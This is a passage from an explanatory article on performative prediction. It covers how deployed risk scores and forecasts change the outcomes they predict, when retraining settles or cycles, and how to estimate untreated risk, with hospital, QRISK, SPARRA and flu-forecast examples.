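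They use the example of a drug with a placebo effect. Suppose 60% of patients would recover if the company announced that figure, and the announcement determines a fifth of the eventual rate:

recovery rate = 0.2 × announced rate + 0.8 × 60%

Announcing 60% would be accurate, but the company would get a slightly lower squared error by announcing 63.3%, after which 60.7% of patients would recover. If the announcement determined at least half of the eventual rate, the company would score best by announcing that the drug cures everyone.

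In the traffic example, a navigation service predicts which of two roads is less busy, and drivers then crowd onto that road. If the service updates faster than drivers can adapt and drivers respond strongly, minimizing the long-run error makes traffic swing from one road to the other, whereas honest retraining would have settled down. These results come from algebra and simulations with a linear response, so they show that an accuracy target can reward causing such swings, but not how often real forecasters do so.

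### Which risk should the model predict?

The hospital's cycle arose because doctors compared two different kinds of prediction with the same 30% threshold. The first model predicted what would happen without early treatment, because nobody had received it yet. The second predicted what would happen under the treatment policy of the time. Only the first prediction was a sound basis for deciding whether to treat.

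| Target | Flagged patient's risk | Use | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk under the current policy | 20% | Planning beds and staff | Recent records under that policy, and new ones whenever it changes |
| Risk without treatment | 40% | Deciding whom to treat | Comparable untreated patients, or a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect |

Simple retraining suits the first target, but for the second it can remove the information doctors need. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls this "updating away useful signals".

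*Prediction meets causal inference* defines untreated risk as the probability that the event would happen within a given time if nobody received the treatment. For a couple considering IVF, this could be the chance of a natural pregnancy. Nobody observes that outcome for couples who go ahead with IVF, so a developer has to infer it from other couples.

Training only on people who aren't taking the treatment may not be enough, because some of them may start it during the study. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* explains this problem using QRISK, a British score for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Guidelines suggest considering statins, which lower cholesterol, for people whose risk is above 10%. Suppose a group's untreated risk is 12%, and soon after the study begins half of them start a drug that reduces it by 40%. The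 recorded risk will be 9.6%, so a model trained on these records will predict that similar people are below the threshold for considering the drug, even though their untreated risk is above it.

The hospital could estimate the untreated risk from records that predate the score, but these become outdated. Randomly withholding the score from some patients keeps the data current but raises the ethical problem described earlier. The hospital could also use the records of patients whom doctors chose not to treat, provided it had recorded everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome.

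Another option is to combine recent records with a trial's estimate of the treatment's effect. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) develops such a method, which can work with limited health records, and warns that its accuracy depends on the causal estimates it starts from. In the hospital, 20% of treated patients deteriorate. If a trial shows that treatment halves the risk, the untreated risk is 0.20/0.5, or 40%. If the trial wrongly put the reduction at only 30%, the estimate would be 0.20/0.7, or about 29%, and doctors would stop treating patients who need treatment.

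To decide whom to treat, doctors need each patient's risk with treatment as well as without it. Two patients may both have a 40% risk untreated, which treatment reduces to 20% for one and 39% for the other. *Prediction Under Interventions* covers both the risk if a patient never starts treatment and the risk if the patient starts now and continues. It also gives ways to check these predictions against long-term records, using liver transplants as an example. An ordinary calibration check would be misleading, because successful treatment makes a correct untreated risk look too high.

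*The risks of risk assessment* (2024) recommends that developers state which risk a model predicts and how that risk accounts for past, new and future treatment. It also notes that prediction researchers seldom use the causal methods needed to estimate the risk without treatment.

Scotland has faced this problem with SPARRA, a score that estimates the risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months for almost everyone in the country. Family doctors can use it to plan care. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes the fourth version, trained on records of 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018. Doctors already had access to the third version during those years. If they used it to prevent some admissions, the new score will understate the risk for patients like those they helped.

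The health service recalculates everyone's score monthly as their records change, but doesn't retrain the model each time. This seems reasonable because a model trained on data up to May 2014 predicted admissions about as well in 2017 as in 2015. Frequent retraining would have improved predictions little and could have added rounds of feedback. But the test couldn't detect feedback from the new score, because doctors weren't using it yet.

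### When the outside world changes too

Real flu data change from winter to winter, partly because of feedback from the forecast and partly for other reasons. Lee and Zrnic analyse retraining on a mixture in which a share αₜ of the data comes from an outside distribution, Pₜ, and the rest depends on the model. The stable model can then change from one round to the next, and retraining follows it.

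The outside share makes the feedback easier to handle. The condition becomes

ε < μ/[(1 − α_min)β]

where α_min is the smallest outside share in any round. In the example where people overreacted to the forecast, ε was 1.2 and the limit was 1. If a quarter of the population never responded to forecasts, the limit would rise to 1.33, and retraining would no longer cycle forever. It would be slow, though, because each round might remove only a tenth of the remaining error.

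Drift in the outside part makes things worse. Lee and Zrnic measure this with regret, the total excess loss compared with deploying the stable model of each round. For repeated risk minimization,

regret ≤ L/(1 − γ) × (initial distance from the stable model + total movement of the stable model)

Here γ = (1 − α_min)εβ/μ is the factor by which retraining shrinks the error, and L limits how fast a model's loss after deployment can change with its parameters. The stable model moves further when the outside distribution changes faster, makes up more of the data, or has a fluctuating share of it.

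Suppose half the population responds to the forecast as in the first flu example, and the other half has a flu rate of 20% whatever the agency publishes. The stable forecast is 20%. Then a new strain raises the second group's rate to 60%, where it stays. The agency still forecasts 20% for that winter, but 40% of people catch flu. Its next three forecasts are 40%, 35% and 36.25%, which approach the new stable forecast of 36%. Retraining therefore nearly corrects the forecast after one winter with a large error.

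If the second group's rate instead alternates between 20% and 60%, the retrained model is always a winter behind. The agency forecasts 15% when 41% of people catch flu, and 41% when 15% do. Forecasting 28% every winter would be better, because it would be wrong by only about 10 points.

Lee and Zrnic found the same contrast in a simulation based on credit records, in which borrowers altered their features to get better scores. A larger outside share led to more regret when the outside part changed at random each round, but to less regret when it stayed fixed. However, low regret is only desirable if the standard it is measured against is a good one. A hospital could have zero regret while deploying the stable model whose predictions lead doctors to give up on patients.

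Neither the condition nor the bound depends on whether P(x|y) is stable. P(x|y) changed in the credit simulation, but in the flu example it can stay the same in both halves of the population. If it does, the agency could use BBSE to estimate this winter's rate instead of publishing last winter's.
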